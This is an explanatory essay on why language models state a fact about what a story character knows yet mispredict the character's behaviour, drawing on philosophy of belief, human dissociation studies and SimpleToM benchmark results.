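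Juliet's mismatch is lasting and systematic, while the commuter's ends as soon as the barrier comes into view. A model that answers the awareness question correctly in almost every story but predicts behaviour wrongly in most of them is more like Juliet. It is reasonable to call such a model an in-between believer, but the label doesn't explain the failure, because it would apply equally to a model that lacks a skill and to one whose habits override the skill it has.

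### What a language model would need in order to believe

All these accounts were developed for creatures that certainly have beliefs. With a language model, we first have to ask what, if anything, it can know or believe. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that people can learn from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, without the dictionary or the snow knowing anything, so carrying information isn't enough for belief.

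Hofweber and colleagues add that truth is the standard for judging a belief. If I am not the head chef of a French restaurant, I can imagine that I am without making a mistake, but I would be wrong to believe it. Basic training adjusts a model to predict text. An accurate picture of the world inside the model is only a means to that end, and a false picture that predicted the text equally well would be just as useful. Hofweber and colleagues therefore doubt that a model with only this training has beliefs. They think further training can change this if human raters reward the model for truthful answers.

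In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue against inferring a system's internal workings from its training goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth in many areas because it helped them do that. A model trained to predict text could likewise come to track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein propose examining the model's internal workings to find out whether it does.

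They look inside the model partly because the usual way of measuring belief relies on payment. Suppose someone thinks rain is 70% likely. She announces a probability *x* of rain and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Announcing 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, while announcing certainty earns her only 70. Anyone who wants money therefore does best by announcing the probability she actually believes. Nobody can pay a language model, and it isn't clear that a model would care about money.

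Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true, on questions where they know the answer and expect the model to know it.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs fit together. If "Paris is in France" registers as true, "Paris is not in France" should register as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't matter. Degrees of belief should roughly follow the laws of probability.
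- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model tends to rely on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it computes its output.

A probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reasons. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that another team had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. Coherence doesn't guarantee belief either, because a model could coherently track what most Westerners believe. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since researchers can't do much with a representation they have to find again for every topic.

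Researchers can check accuracy, coherence and uniformity by reading a model's activations, but information could meet all three conditions without any later layer using it. To test the use condition, they have to change something in the model and see whether its output changes. In a hypothetical example by Herrmann and Levinstein, a model chooses an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers then edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as closer to false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to choose.

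"Use" here means any effect on the output, including the answer to a direct question. In one cited experiment, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark edited candidate representations of truth and checked whether a model still labelled statements correctly as true or false, which tests the model's reports. A representation of Mary's unawareness could pass such a test by controlling the answer to "Is she aware?" and still have no effect on the answer to "Will she pay?" To find out whether a model reports a belief without acting on it, researchers therefore need to edit the representation and check the answers to both questions.

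The results of editing a model's beliefs can be hard to interpret. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, but their outputs would differ. Unless researchers know what a model is trying to do, they can't always say how an edited belief should change its behaviour.

### Beliefs as the best explanation of conduct

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whatever its internal workings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to cases in which a model invents a name for something new and uses it to refer to that thing. These cases are hard to explain if models, like libraries, only pass on what people have written. An interpretationist can explain them by attributing beliefs and intentions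 to the model.

Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that the behaviour must be coherent. If we can't infer anything about what an agent will do in one situation from what it does in another, it has no beliefs in any useful sense. The opposite extreme is an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved that such an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, and those probabilities can count as its beliefs. Real agents fall between the two. Wilder argues that we can't avoid requiring some standard of rationality, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour.

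The best overall interpretation of the commuter is that she believes the bridge is closed and had a lapse on Monday, since this explains her answers, her groan and her detour on Tuesday. A model that rarely walks into walls it has reported can be interpreted the same way. When a model's reports and choices conflict throughout, no single set of beliefs predicts both. Attributing the belief that Mary is unaware predicts one answer and little else, so an interpretationist has little reason to attribute it. Wilder suggests that when outputs don't fit together, different prompts may be bringing out different agents. The believer could be the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model partway through a particular conversation.

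Interpretationists disagree with Herrmann and Levinstein mainly about whether behaviour or internal structure is better evidence of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence because language models did little except produce text and, they wrote, didn't engage in long-term planning. Models that act step by step in games or on computers now give researchers far more behaviour to interpret. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which map internal representations onto beliefs are too fragile without a basis in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. The choice of evidence matters most when a model reports a fact without using it, because a probe may find the fact clearly represented even though the model's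 actions show no sign of it.

### Seven possible causes

Researchers can look for the cause of the gap without first agreeing on what belief is. The accounts above and the basic workings of language models suggest seven causes, and more than one can operate at once. Each should produce a different pattern of results, although the patterns overlap. A reminder, for instance, can help for several reasons, so a remedy's success alone doesn't identify the cause.

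1. The model doesn't notice that the fact is relevant. A reminder should then bring its choices close to the level of its direct answers. A cue such as "consider what Mary knows" should work nearly as well, and is the cleaner test, because it leaves the model to work out the fact for itself.

2. The choice takes too many steps for one forward pass. Reasoning text should help, and should help more when the choice depends on a longer chain of inferences. A reminder should help somewhat, since it removes a step. Without either, the model should guess, which puts its score near chance.

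3. A stronger response competes with the correct one. Errors should run in one direction and can push the score well below chance. The same model should do very well on stories where the habitual response happens to be right, such as one in which the packet is transparent and Mary sees the mould.

4. The model has stored the fact in a way that is tied to one form of question. This applies mainly to facts learned in training. The model should answer questions worded like its training text and fail when the wording changes, even if the new question is just as direct. Putting the fact in the prompt should restore its use.

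5. No path leads from the internal representation to the output. A probe can read the fact, but editing the representation changes the choice very little. If the same edit does change the direct answer, the path reaches the report and not the choice. If it changes neither, the researchers may have edited the wrong thing.

6. Another aim wins. The model takes the fact into account and overrides it, as the commuter does when she wants to photograph the repairs. A model trained to encourage safe behaviour might say that Mary will report the mould because that is what people ought to do. Its reasoning text may state the fact and then set it aside, and new instructions about what to aim for should change the choice without any further information about the fact.

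7. The test is faulty, or its two questions don't depend on the same fact. "Was it reasonable to pay?" could mean "reasonable given what Mary knew" or "a good idea, given the mould", and the answer "no" is correct on the second reading. People should then stumble over the same items, and clearer wording should shrink the gap. Human studies have this problem too: as Jessica Hullman (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, notes, it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are or whether they are consistent, and a large body of research examines what affects the beliefs that people report.

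## Evidence from children, patients and healthy adults

Psychologists have studied gaps between what people report and what they do in patients with brain damage, young children and university students. Some people use information they can't report, while others state a fact correctly and then choose as if they didn't know it. Only the second group resembles the model in the Mary story. But research on the first group is older, and the disputes about it show how easily a difference between two tests can be mistaken for a difference in what someone knows.

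### Patients who use what they can't report

In the early 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested DB, a man who went blind in half of his visual field after surgery on his primary visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain through which most visual signals pass. They flashed lights in the blind area and asked him to guess where each one was. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements matched the positions of the lights only weakly, but the match was very clear when he reached for them with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

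Some patients use such information in ordinary movement too. Augusto mentions people with blindsight who reach for objects in the blind area with a suitable grasp, or who steer round obstacles in a room without anyone asking them to guess.

It is less certain how unaware these patients are. A patient who has to guess must give an answer, however faint the impression, but if she is asked whether she saw anything, she can say no whenever the impression seems too faint to count as seeing. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* notes that patients who locate flashes accurately will class the same flashes as blanks if they have that option. Most researchers offered only "yes" and "no", and *Seeing without Seeing* raises the possibility that blindsight is conscious vision of very poor quality, which a yes-or-no question would miss. DB spoke of "feelings" when something appeared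 in his blind area. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) studied SL, a patient whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, and found that whether she seemed to have blindsight depended on how they asked her to describe her experience.

Amnesia is a second well-known example. Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could form almost no new conscious memories after a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is very awkward at first. Over three days he made fewer and fewer errors, as healthy people do, but each day he did not remember having done the task before.

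H.M. clearly learned something he couldn't report. He couldn't report that he had practised, but that fact isn't what guided his hand, and healthy people can't describe what guides theirs either. The Mary story is a stricter comparison because both answers should depend on the same fact, that she is unaware of the mould.

### Children who look one way and answer another

*Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* describes the usual test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for the marble. Children aged three and younger reliably choose the box, because that is where the marble is. Models make the same error about Mary, but these children also go wrong when asked where Sally *thinks* the marble is, so their wrong prediction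 does not contradict what they say she believes.

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner acted out a similar story about a mouse called Sam, whose quarters had two exits, one near each of two boxes. While Sam slept, another mouse moved his cheese from one box to the other. The experimenter wondered aloud where Sam would look, recorded which exit the child watched, and then asked the child directly. Among children aged between 2 years 11 months and 4 years 5 months, about 90% watched the exit near the box where Sam had left the cheese, but only about 45% named that exit when asked. So at least 45% looked at the right exit and then named the wrong one. Younger children both watched and named the wrong exit.

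In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested much younger children, infants of 15 months. Infants can't answer questions, so they measured how long each one looked at a scene, assuming that infants look longer at what surprises them. An actor hid a toy, and the toy moved while she was away. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* recounts, the infants looked longer when she searched in the toy's new location than when she searched where she had left it. If they expected her to act on her false belief, people use information about beliefs more than two years before they can report it.

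Infants may look longer at a scene without understanding beliefs, merely because its colours, shapes and movements differ more from what came before. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the actor with a newcomer who had seen nothing, and 16-month-olds still expected her to act on the first actor's belief. The infants didn't treat what they were tracking as belonging to one person, as they would have to if they understood it as a belief.

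The replication record is poor, especially for anticipatory looking, which tracks where children look before a character acts. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to reproduce an influential result with two-year-olds, first with 48 children and then with 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers using the original materials, with two of the original researchers taking part in the study. Only about half of the toddlers looked towards the place where the character was about to act, even when they didn't need to consider a false belief to predict the action. If children don't anticipate the action, where they look can't show what they think the character believes. Zimmer's doctoral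 thesis cites a review of 65 published and unpublished studies in which failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, has carried out the largest test so far. Its organisers included researchers who had reported the original effects and others who had failed to replicate them. They began by testing whether viewers distinguish a character who knows something from one who doesn't, a simpler distinction than that between true and false belief. In their animation, a chaser pursues a fugitive through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The fugitive hides in one box and then moves to the other. In one condition, the chaser sees all this. In the other, the chaser leaves before the fugitive comes out of the tunnel and returns when the fugitive is already in the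 second box. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the researchers record which exit the viewer watches.

Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Adults watched the fugitive's exit when the chaser knew where the fugitive was and showed no preference when the chaser didn't know. Toddlers watched the fugitive's exit in both conditions and, according to Zimmer, did so even more when the chaser didn't know. Taken at face value, this means the toddlers made the mistake that models make about Mary, expecting a character to act on a fact it couldn't know. Zimmer suspects that the animation explains the result instead, because the two conditions differed in timing and may have demanded too much of toddlers.

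The ManyBabies experiment didn't test false beliefs, so it neither confirms nor refutes Onishi and Baillargeon, but it does weaken the idea that looking reliably shows what toddlers know about other minds. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, add that no sample size will settle whether a longer look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. The infant findings are too unreliable to build on, and Clements and Perner's result is better evidence for use without report because it concerned older children, who could at least answer a question.

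### Rules that people state and don't follow

In 1996 Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanja Rapus published the card-sorting result that Dienes and Perner later tried to explain. In a typical version, a child sorts cards showing red trucks and blue stars into two trays, one marked with a blue truck and the other with a red star. The child first plays the colour game, in which red trucks go with the red star. The experimenter then announces the shape game, in which red trucks go with the blue truck. Most three-year-olds can show where trucks go in the shape game, but when handed a red truck a moment later, they put it with the red star. They also keep to the first rule if they start with shape and switch to colour. Most children can switch by the age of four or five, but older children can still fail harder versions of the task. In one computerised version, about half of six-year-olds kept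 to the old rule.

Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The development of executive function in early childhood*, explain this by the complexity of the rules that children can formulate and use. Each game needs only simple rules, such as "trucks go here". Switching requires a rule about which rules to use, such as "if we're playing the shape game, then trucks go here". A three-year-old could hold both sets of simple rules and still have no way of choosing between them. On this account the child lacks the rule for choosing, whereas on Dienes and Perner's account the old response is too strong.

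Adults with damage to the frontal lobes can behave in a similar way. Neurologists had long known of patients who repeated an instruction correctly but didn't carry it out. In 1996 John Duncan and his colleagues named this failure goal neglect and introduced a task that also produces it in healthy people. Pairs of characters appear briefly, one on the left of a screen and one on the right, and the participant reads aloud the letters on one side and ignores any digits. Near the end of each series a sign appears in the middle. A plus means the participant should now read from the right, and a minus means the left. Some participants kept reading from the same side as if no sign had appeared, but could explain what the signs meant when asked afterwards.

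Goal neglect was common among the patients with frontal lobe damage. In the general population, it was common among people who scored well below average on a reasoning test and rare among those who scored above average. Duncan's group later found that longer instructions caused more neglect, even when the extra rules didn't apply to the current trials. This makes it less likely that participants were too busy to respond to the sign. People seem to have a limited capacity for holding a set of instructions together, and an instruction can stop guiding their behaviour even though they still remember it.

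Goal neglect differs importantly from the Mary story because people neglect an instruction about what to do, whereas someone has to infer what Mary will do from the fact that she is unaware. A closer parallel to goal neglect would be a model that can repeat a line of its own instructions and then breaks it.

### When the question is as hard as the task

Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys noticed in 2001 that the card-sorting experiments compared an easy question with a hard task. The question "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" doesn't mention colour, so it doesn't suggest the wrong tray. But the card the child has to sort shows a red truck, and its colour suggests the tray where red things have been going for the past few minutes. Munakata and Yerys therefore asked a question that contained the same conflict between colour and shape.

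| What the child has to do | Does colour point to the wrong tray? | Typical three-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" | No | Correct |
| Answer "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?" | Yes | Often wrong |
| Sort a card with a red truck by shape | Yes | Often wrong |

With the harder question, the gap between knowing and doing disappeared. Children who couldn't sort the red truck generally couldn't say where it went either. Munakata explains this by proposing that knowledge comes in degrees. A weak grasp of the new rule is enough for a correct response when nothing competes with it, but not when a well-practised old rule does, whether the child speaks or moves a card.

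Munakata and Yerys showed that the failure has nothing to do with a divide between speech and action, since children also failed in speech as soon as the question contained a conflict. The children did know that trucks go with the truck, and the study didn't show otherwise. A defender of the original result can therefore object, with some reason, that the new question no longer tests whether a child knows the rule. On this view, the question is as hard as sorting because the child has to apply the rule to a particular card and say the result aloud.

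The objection applies beyond card sorting, because any claim that a person or model has knowledge but doesn't use it rests on two tests, and two tests are almost never equally hard. One may require more steps, suggest a wrong answer more strongly, or require more confidence before a person responds. The dispute over blindsight is about confidence. In the Mary story, the question about what she will do takes an extra step and has a more tempting wrong answer than the awareness question. A matched question might be "Mary is carrying mouldy chips to the cashier. Does she know that she has something to complain about?" If a model that usually gets the awareness question right fails this one, its gap is of the same kind as the one in card sorting. If it answers correctly but still predicts that she will complain, the gap is harder to attribute to unequal difficulty.

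### What a dissociation can prove

When a person or group does well on one test and badly on another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. It is weak evidence that the two tests depend on different mental abilities. Suppose that both tests depend only on how strongly a child remembers a rule, and that answering a question about the rule requires a strength of 3 while sorting a card by it requires 7. A child with a strength of 5 will answer correctly and sort wrongly, even though both tasks depend on the same memory.

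A double dissociation adds a second person with the opposite pattern, and a single strength of knowledge can't produce both patterns. Suppose that people's report and use scores both depend only on how strong their knowledge is, and that neither score falls as that strength rises. If Ann has a higher report score than Ben, her knowledge must be stronger, so her use score must be at least as high as his. If Ben's use score is higher than Ann's by more than chance variation, the scores must depend on at least two quantities. Matching the difficulty of the tests no longer matters much, because a difference in difficulty alone can't explain both patterns.

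In a 1995 study, Antoine Bechara and his colleagues showed patients coloured slides and followed one colour with a loud horn. Healthy people soon begin to sweat slightly when that colour appears, and they can say which colour it was. A patient with damage to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, could say which colour came before the horn but didn't sweat when she saw it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for new conscious memories, sweated at the right colour but couldn't say which one it was. A third patient, with damage to both regions, did neither. If a bodily response counts as use, the first patient could report what she had learned but didn't use it, while the second used it but couldn't report it. The study had only three patients, but a difference in difficulty between reporting and sweating can't explain why the first two showed opposite patterns.

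Even a double dissociation shows only that performance depends on more than one quantity. It doesn't show where those quantities lie in the system, so it doesn't prove that the mind contains two separate stores of knowledge. In 1995 David Plaut described a neural network trained to map written words to their meanings. Damage in one place mainly harmed its reading of concrete words and damage in another mainly harmed its reading of abstract words, although no part of the network was reserved for either.

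Most findings that healthy people can report information without using it are single dissociations, and so is the Mary result. A model that says Mary is unaware but mispredicts what she does could have one weak representation of her unawareness, which is enough to answer the easier question about her awareness but not the harder one about her behaviour. A double dissociation would also require a second model, or the same model after different training, that predicts behaviour better than the first and answers the awareness question worse.

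### Adults who forget what others don't know

Adults answer the question about Sally and her marble correctly, but they make related mistakes. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, had participants sit opposite a "director" who told them which objects to move around a grid of shelves. Before the game, each participant hid an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a paper bag. The director then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both of them could see. Although participants knew that the director didn't know what was in the bag, about seven in ten tried to move it at least once in four such trials, and nearly half did so at least twice. Participants also made these errors in a second experiment, where they believed that the director was mistaken about the bag's contents.

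This is the closest parallel to the Mary story in healthy adults. In both cases, one person can't know what is in a container, but the hidden contents affect how others interpret or predict that person's behaviour. But the adults made errors on only a minority of trials overall, while Llama-3.1-8B mispredicted behaviour most of the time.

*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* disputes that the adults made a mistake. Keysar's directors followed a script that had them use oddly vague phrases at the critical moments. Someone choosing her own words would probably have said "the cassette". Listeners who count on speakers to be that precise can usually pay little attention to what the speaker sees, and they go wrong only when an experimenter breaks the convention. An unnatural test can therefore turn a sensible habit into an error. The wording of the question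 about whether Mary's purchase was "reasonable" may cause the same kind of error in a model.

But odd phrasing doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a later version of the game, adults made more errors when they had to interpret instructions from the speaker's point of view than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule. Both conditions required people to hold back an obvious response, which partly answers the matched-difficulty objection.

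The same bias appears when people estimate what others know. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) replaced Sally's basket and box with a long sandbox, in which the object could be hidden anywhere. Participants indicated where a character with a false belief would search, and the researchers measured in centimetres how far each answer was shifted towards the object's real location. Both preschoolers and adults showed this bias. The sandbox can detect a bias too small to change a choice between two containers. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) observe that tests suited to healthy adults generally find such egocentric errors.

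People who know something often overestimate how much of it others know, which economists and psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In a 1990 demonstration, Elizabeth Newton asked Stanford students to tap out the rhythm of familiar songs for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the songs, but they identified only 3 out of 120. Every tapper could have explained that the listener heard only knocking on a table, but the tappers could hear the melody in their heads, and this still affected their predictions.

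The human cases don't show that language models inherited this bias from human writing. People have their own point of view, which they have to set aside to take someone else's. A model reading about Mary has only the story, and its errors look egocentric because the story includes what the narrator knows about the mould.

### A story remembered and not applied

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) describes experiments in which students had to work out how a doctor could use rays to destroy a patient's stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they add up where they meet. About one student in ten thought of this without help.

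Gick and Holyoak first gave other students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but small groups can pass. The general divides his army, sends a small group down each road, and has them all arrive together. In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, then wrote down what they could remember of each. After a short break they got the tumour problem. Twelve also read a sentence saying that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them found the solution. Of the 15 who didn't get that sentence, 3 found it, though 2 of those 3 gave only part of it and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

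Poor memory doesn't explain the difference. The researchers divided the general's story into 43 statements, and students without the hint had recalled 33.5 of them on average, compared with 32.1 for students with it. The matched-difficulty objection doesn't apply in its usual form either, because Gick and Holyoak compared two randomly chosen groups on the *same* problem. The groups differed only in the hint, a single sentence that didn't mention armies, roads or rays. Comparing a choice with and without a cue is a better design than comparing a question with a choice, and researchers can use it on both people and models.

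The failure is less extreme with fewer distractions. When the general's story was the only one students had to memorise, 43% solved the problem before any hint and 76% had solved it by the end. It made no difference whether they read the problem before or after the story, although one would expect having the problem in mind to make the story's relevance obvious. Pedone (2001) gives similar proportions in summarising the work from 1980 and 1983, with about 10% finding the solution without a story, 30% with one, and roughly another 50% after the hint.

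However, some students who know that a story is relevant still can't work out how it applies to a new problem. In another experiment, students had to devise their own plan for the general, and 22 of 45 thought of dividing the army. They then got the tumour problem, with advice to use the first problem if they could. Only 9 of the 22 (41%) came up with converging rays, although they had invented the same idea themselves a few minutes earlier. Among students who read the finished story and got similar advice, 76% succeeded. The figure was 49% when the general in the story divided his army to stage an impressive parade.

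Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to get people to use a story unprompted. Asking them to summarise it, or adding a sentence that stated its general principle, helped little. Students did better when they read two stories with the same solution and described what the stories had in common, and those who described the shared principle well were the most likely to apply it. Apparently, people link a stated principle to the story it came with, and are more likely to apply a principle elsewhere if they have worked it out from two different stories.

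### Where the likeness to a language model ends

The students with the general's story are the best human match for a model that doesn't notice that a fact is relevant. They could reproduce the story in detail and used it after a hint, much as some models predict behaviour better after a reminder of their own earlier answer. But Gick and Holyoak's hint didn't repeat the story's content, so it is closer to a cue such as "consider what Mary knows" than to such a reminder.

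Card sorting is a better match for a model whose errors run in one direction. A three-year-old who says where the trucks go and then puts the red truck in the other tray is not guessing, and neither is a model that scores well below chance. The comparison is closest when the model answers both questions in one conversation, because the child sorts the card moments after stating the rule and can remember stating it.

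Like the model, Keysar's participants mistakenly let a fact that another person couldn't know affect how they understood her. The cause may be different, for the reasons already given.

The cases in which people used information without reporting it are poor guides to language models. DB, H.M. and the children watching for Sam could show with a finger, a hand or their gaze something they didn't show in speech. The brain controls these responses through partly separate pathways, so a person's movements can draw on information that their speech doesn't. A language model has no hand or eye to respond with. It produces both "Mary is unaware" and "Mary will report the mould" as text, through the same final layer, and when it moves through a maze or operates a computer, it writes out the move and another program carries it out. If its answers and choices draw on different information, the separation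 has to arise earlier, in how the same network processes two different questions.

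## Experiments that ask a model about a fact and then ask it to use the fact

To test whether a model uses a fact it can state, researchers can ask it two questions about the same story, one about the fact and one whose answer depends on it. SimpleToM, the source of the Mary story, does this with facts about what other people know. Other tests do it with a model's own opinions, textbook rules and faults in a question. All of these comparisons are less reliable when the two questions are poorly matched.

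### How SimpleToM works

SimpleToM has 1,147 two-sentence stories. The first sentence gives a fact the main character is unlikely to know, and in the second the character acts without learning it. Each story comes with the same three questions as Mary's: whether the character is likely to be aware of the fact, which of two things the character will do next, and whether it was reasonable to do what an unaware person would do. The stories cover ten kinds of situation in which people lack information, including groceries, second-hand goods, locked phones and misconduct that nobody saw.

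Gu and colleagues wrote one example for each situation and had four language models produce 3,600 stories in the same style. Three crowdworkers then checked each story on four points:

- The fact is out of the ordinary.
- The character would be unlikely to notice it.
- The first action is likely only if the character doesn't know the fact.
- The second action is likely only if the character does know it.

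A single "no" from any of the three workers excluded a story, and about two-thirds of the stories failed. The last two checks matter most here because they establish that the right action depends on what the character knows.

One serious weakness of the design is that every character is unaware, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no" and the right judgment is always "reasonable". Gu and colleagues left out informed characters on purpose, because a model that ignored what people know and used only the facts would still predict an informed character's action correctly. That is a good reason to leave them out of the action questions, but the awareness question needs them, because a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The high awareness scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that models work out what each character knows.

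### What the models scored

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5 by the time they presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-5 is the newest model in the study, and OpenAI released it in August 2025, so the results don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

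| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Newer models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5 predicted actions about as well as GPT-4, and o1 did much worse than o1-preview. The last four models in the table write a chain of thought before every answer, and o1-preview produced an average of 536 word fragments before predicting what a character in a two-sentence story would do. But longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to help much. When Gu and colleagues set o1 to reason with more effort, its action score rose only from 58.8% to 60.2%. If o1 had failed only because it lacked room for an extra step, more reasoning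 should have helped more.

The matched-difficulty objection applies to these scores, since the action question takes one more inference than the awareness question and the judgment question arguably takes two more. Gu and colleagues collected one human answer to each of the 150 questions about 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less than the models' between the awareness question and the other two. The sample is small (with 50 answers per question type, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points), but the result makes it unlikely that the later questions are too hard or too confusing for anyone to answer.

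### Errors in one direction

A model that guessed at random on 1,147 two-option questions would get about 574 right. The standard deviation would be √(1147 × ½ × ½), or about 17 questions, so its score would fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. GPT-4o got about 175 judgment questions right, which is more than 20 standard deviations below 574 and too low to be bad luck. Reversing every one of its judgments would raise its score to almost 85%.

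A model that always chose "no" and "not reasonable" would also get every awareness question right and every judgment question wrong, without any reasoning about people. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings of the judgment question, and one of them helps to rule out this explanation. In that version, the model has to say whether it was *wrong* of Mary to pay for the chips instead of reporting the mould, so the negative answer is correct. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 30% on any of the wordings, so these three models were finding fault with the characters.

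A score near 50% looks like guessing, but it can also hide systematic errors. GPT-4o scored 49.5% on predicting actions. On stories about health products, however, the models predicted actions almost as well as they judged awareness, so GPT-4o must have been wrong more often than right across the other stories combined. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert when a story involves health. A simpler explanation is that buying the product is the obvious next step after a sales pitch, whether or not a model considers what the buyer knows. In a typical story, a sports therapist praises a recovery cream to an athlete, and the cream contains a banned substance. The models still tended to call the purchase unreasonable, which fits this explanation.

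Llama-3.1-8B seems to have guessed on the judgment questions, where it scored 54.6%. It predicted the action correctly in 38.5% of the stories. If its judgments were unrelated to its predictions, we would expect it to get only the judgment right in 0.615 × 0.546 = 34% of the stories and only the action right in 0.385 × 0.454 = 17%. The actual figures were 33% and 17%, so the two were apparently unrelated.

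### Where the reasoning about the snake goes wrong

GPT-4o's written reasoning about the snake in Emily's toolbox suggests how a systematic error can arise. The reasoning goes wrong at the words "given that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake", which attribute the narrator's knowledge to the neighbour. The model then rejects the option of helping to carry the toolbox, because the neighbour might get bitten. Keysar's participants made a similar mistake when they let the hidden tape affect how they understood the director.

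The reasoning after that mistake is sensible, and its conclusion would be right for a neighbour who had looked inside. More reasoning from there would only strengthen the wrong answer. The model needs to work out what the neighbour knows before going further. When Gu and colleagues added "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of" to the instructions, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour did not know about the snake, and predicted that the neighbour would offer to help.

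### Reminders, cues and written reasoning

Gu and colleagues tried reminders and several other kinds of help on three models. One prompt was a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, and another was a general chain-of-thought instruction to think step by step. They also tried a version of each prompt that included a cue, the sentence about what each person is aware of. Each cell gives the action score and then the judgment score.

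| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| General instruction | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
| Instruction with awareness cue | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
| General chain of thought | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Chain of thought with awareness cue | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
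| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Reminder and chain of thought with cue | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted actions almost as accurately as it answered the awareness question. General chain of thought helped it much less and didn't help Llama-3.1-405B at all. Adding the awareness cue to the chain-of-thought prompt brought all three models close to their accuracy with a reminder, and GPT-4o exceeded it. The cue didn't state what anyone knew, so the models must have inferred it. This is consistent with models getting action questions wrong mainly because they don't identify the character's knowledge as relevant.

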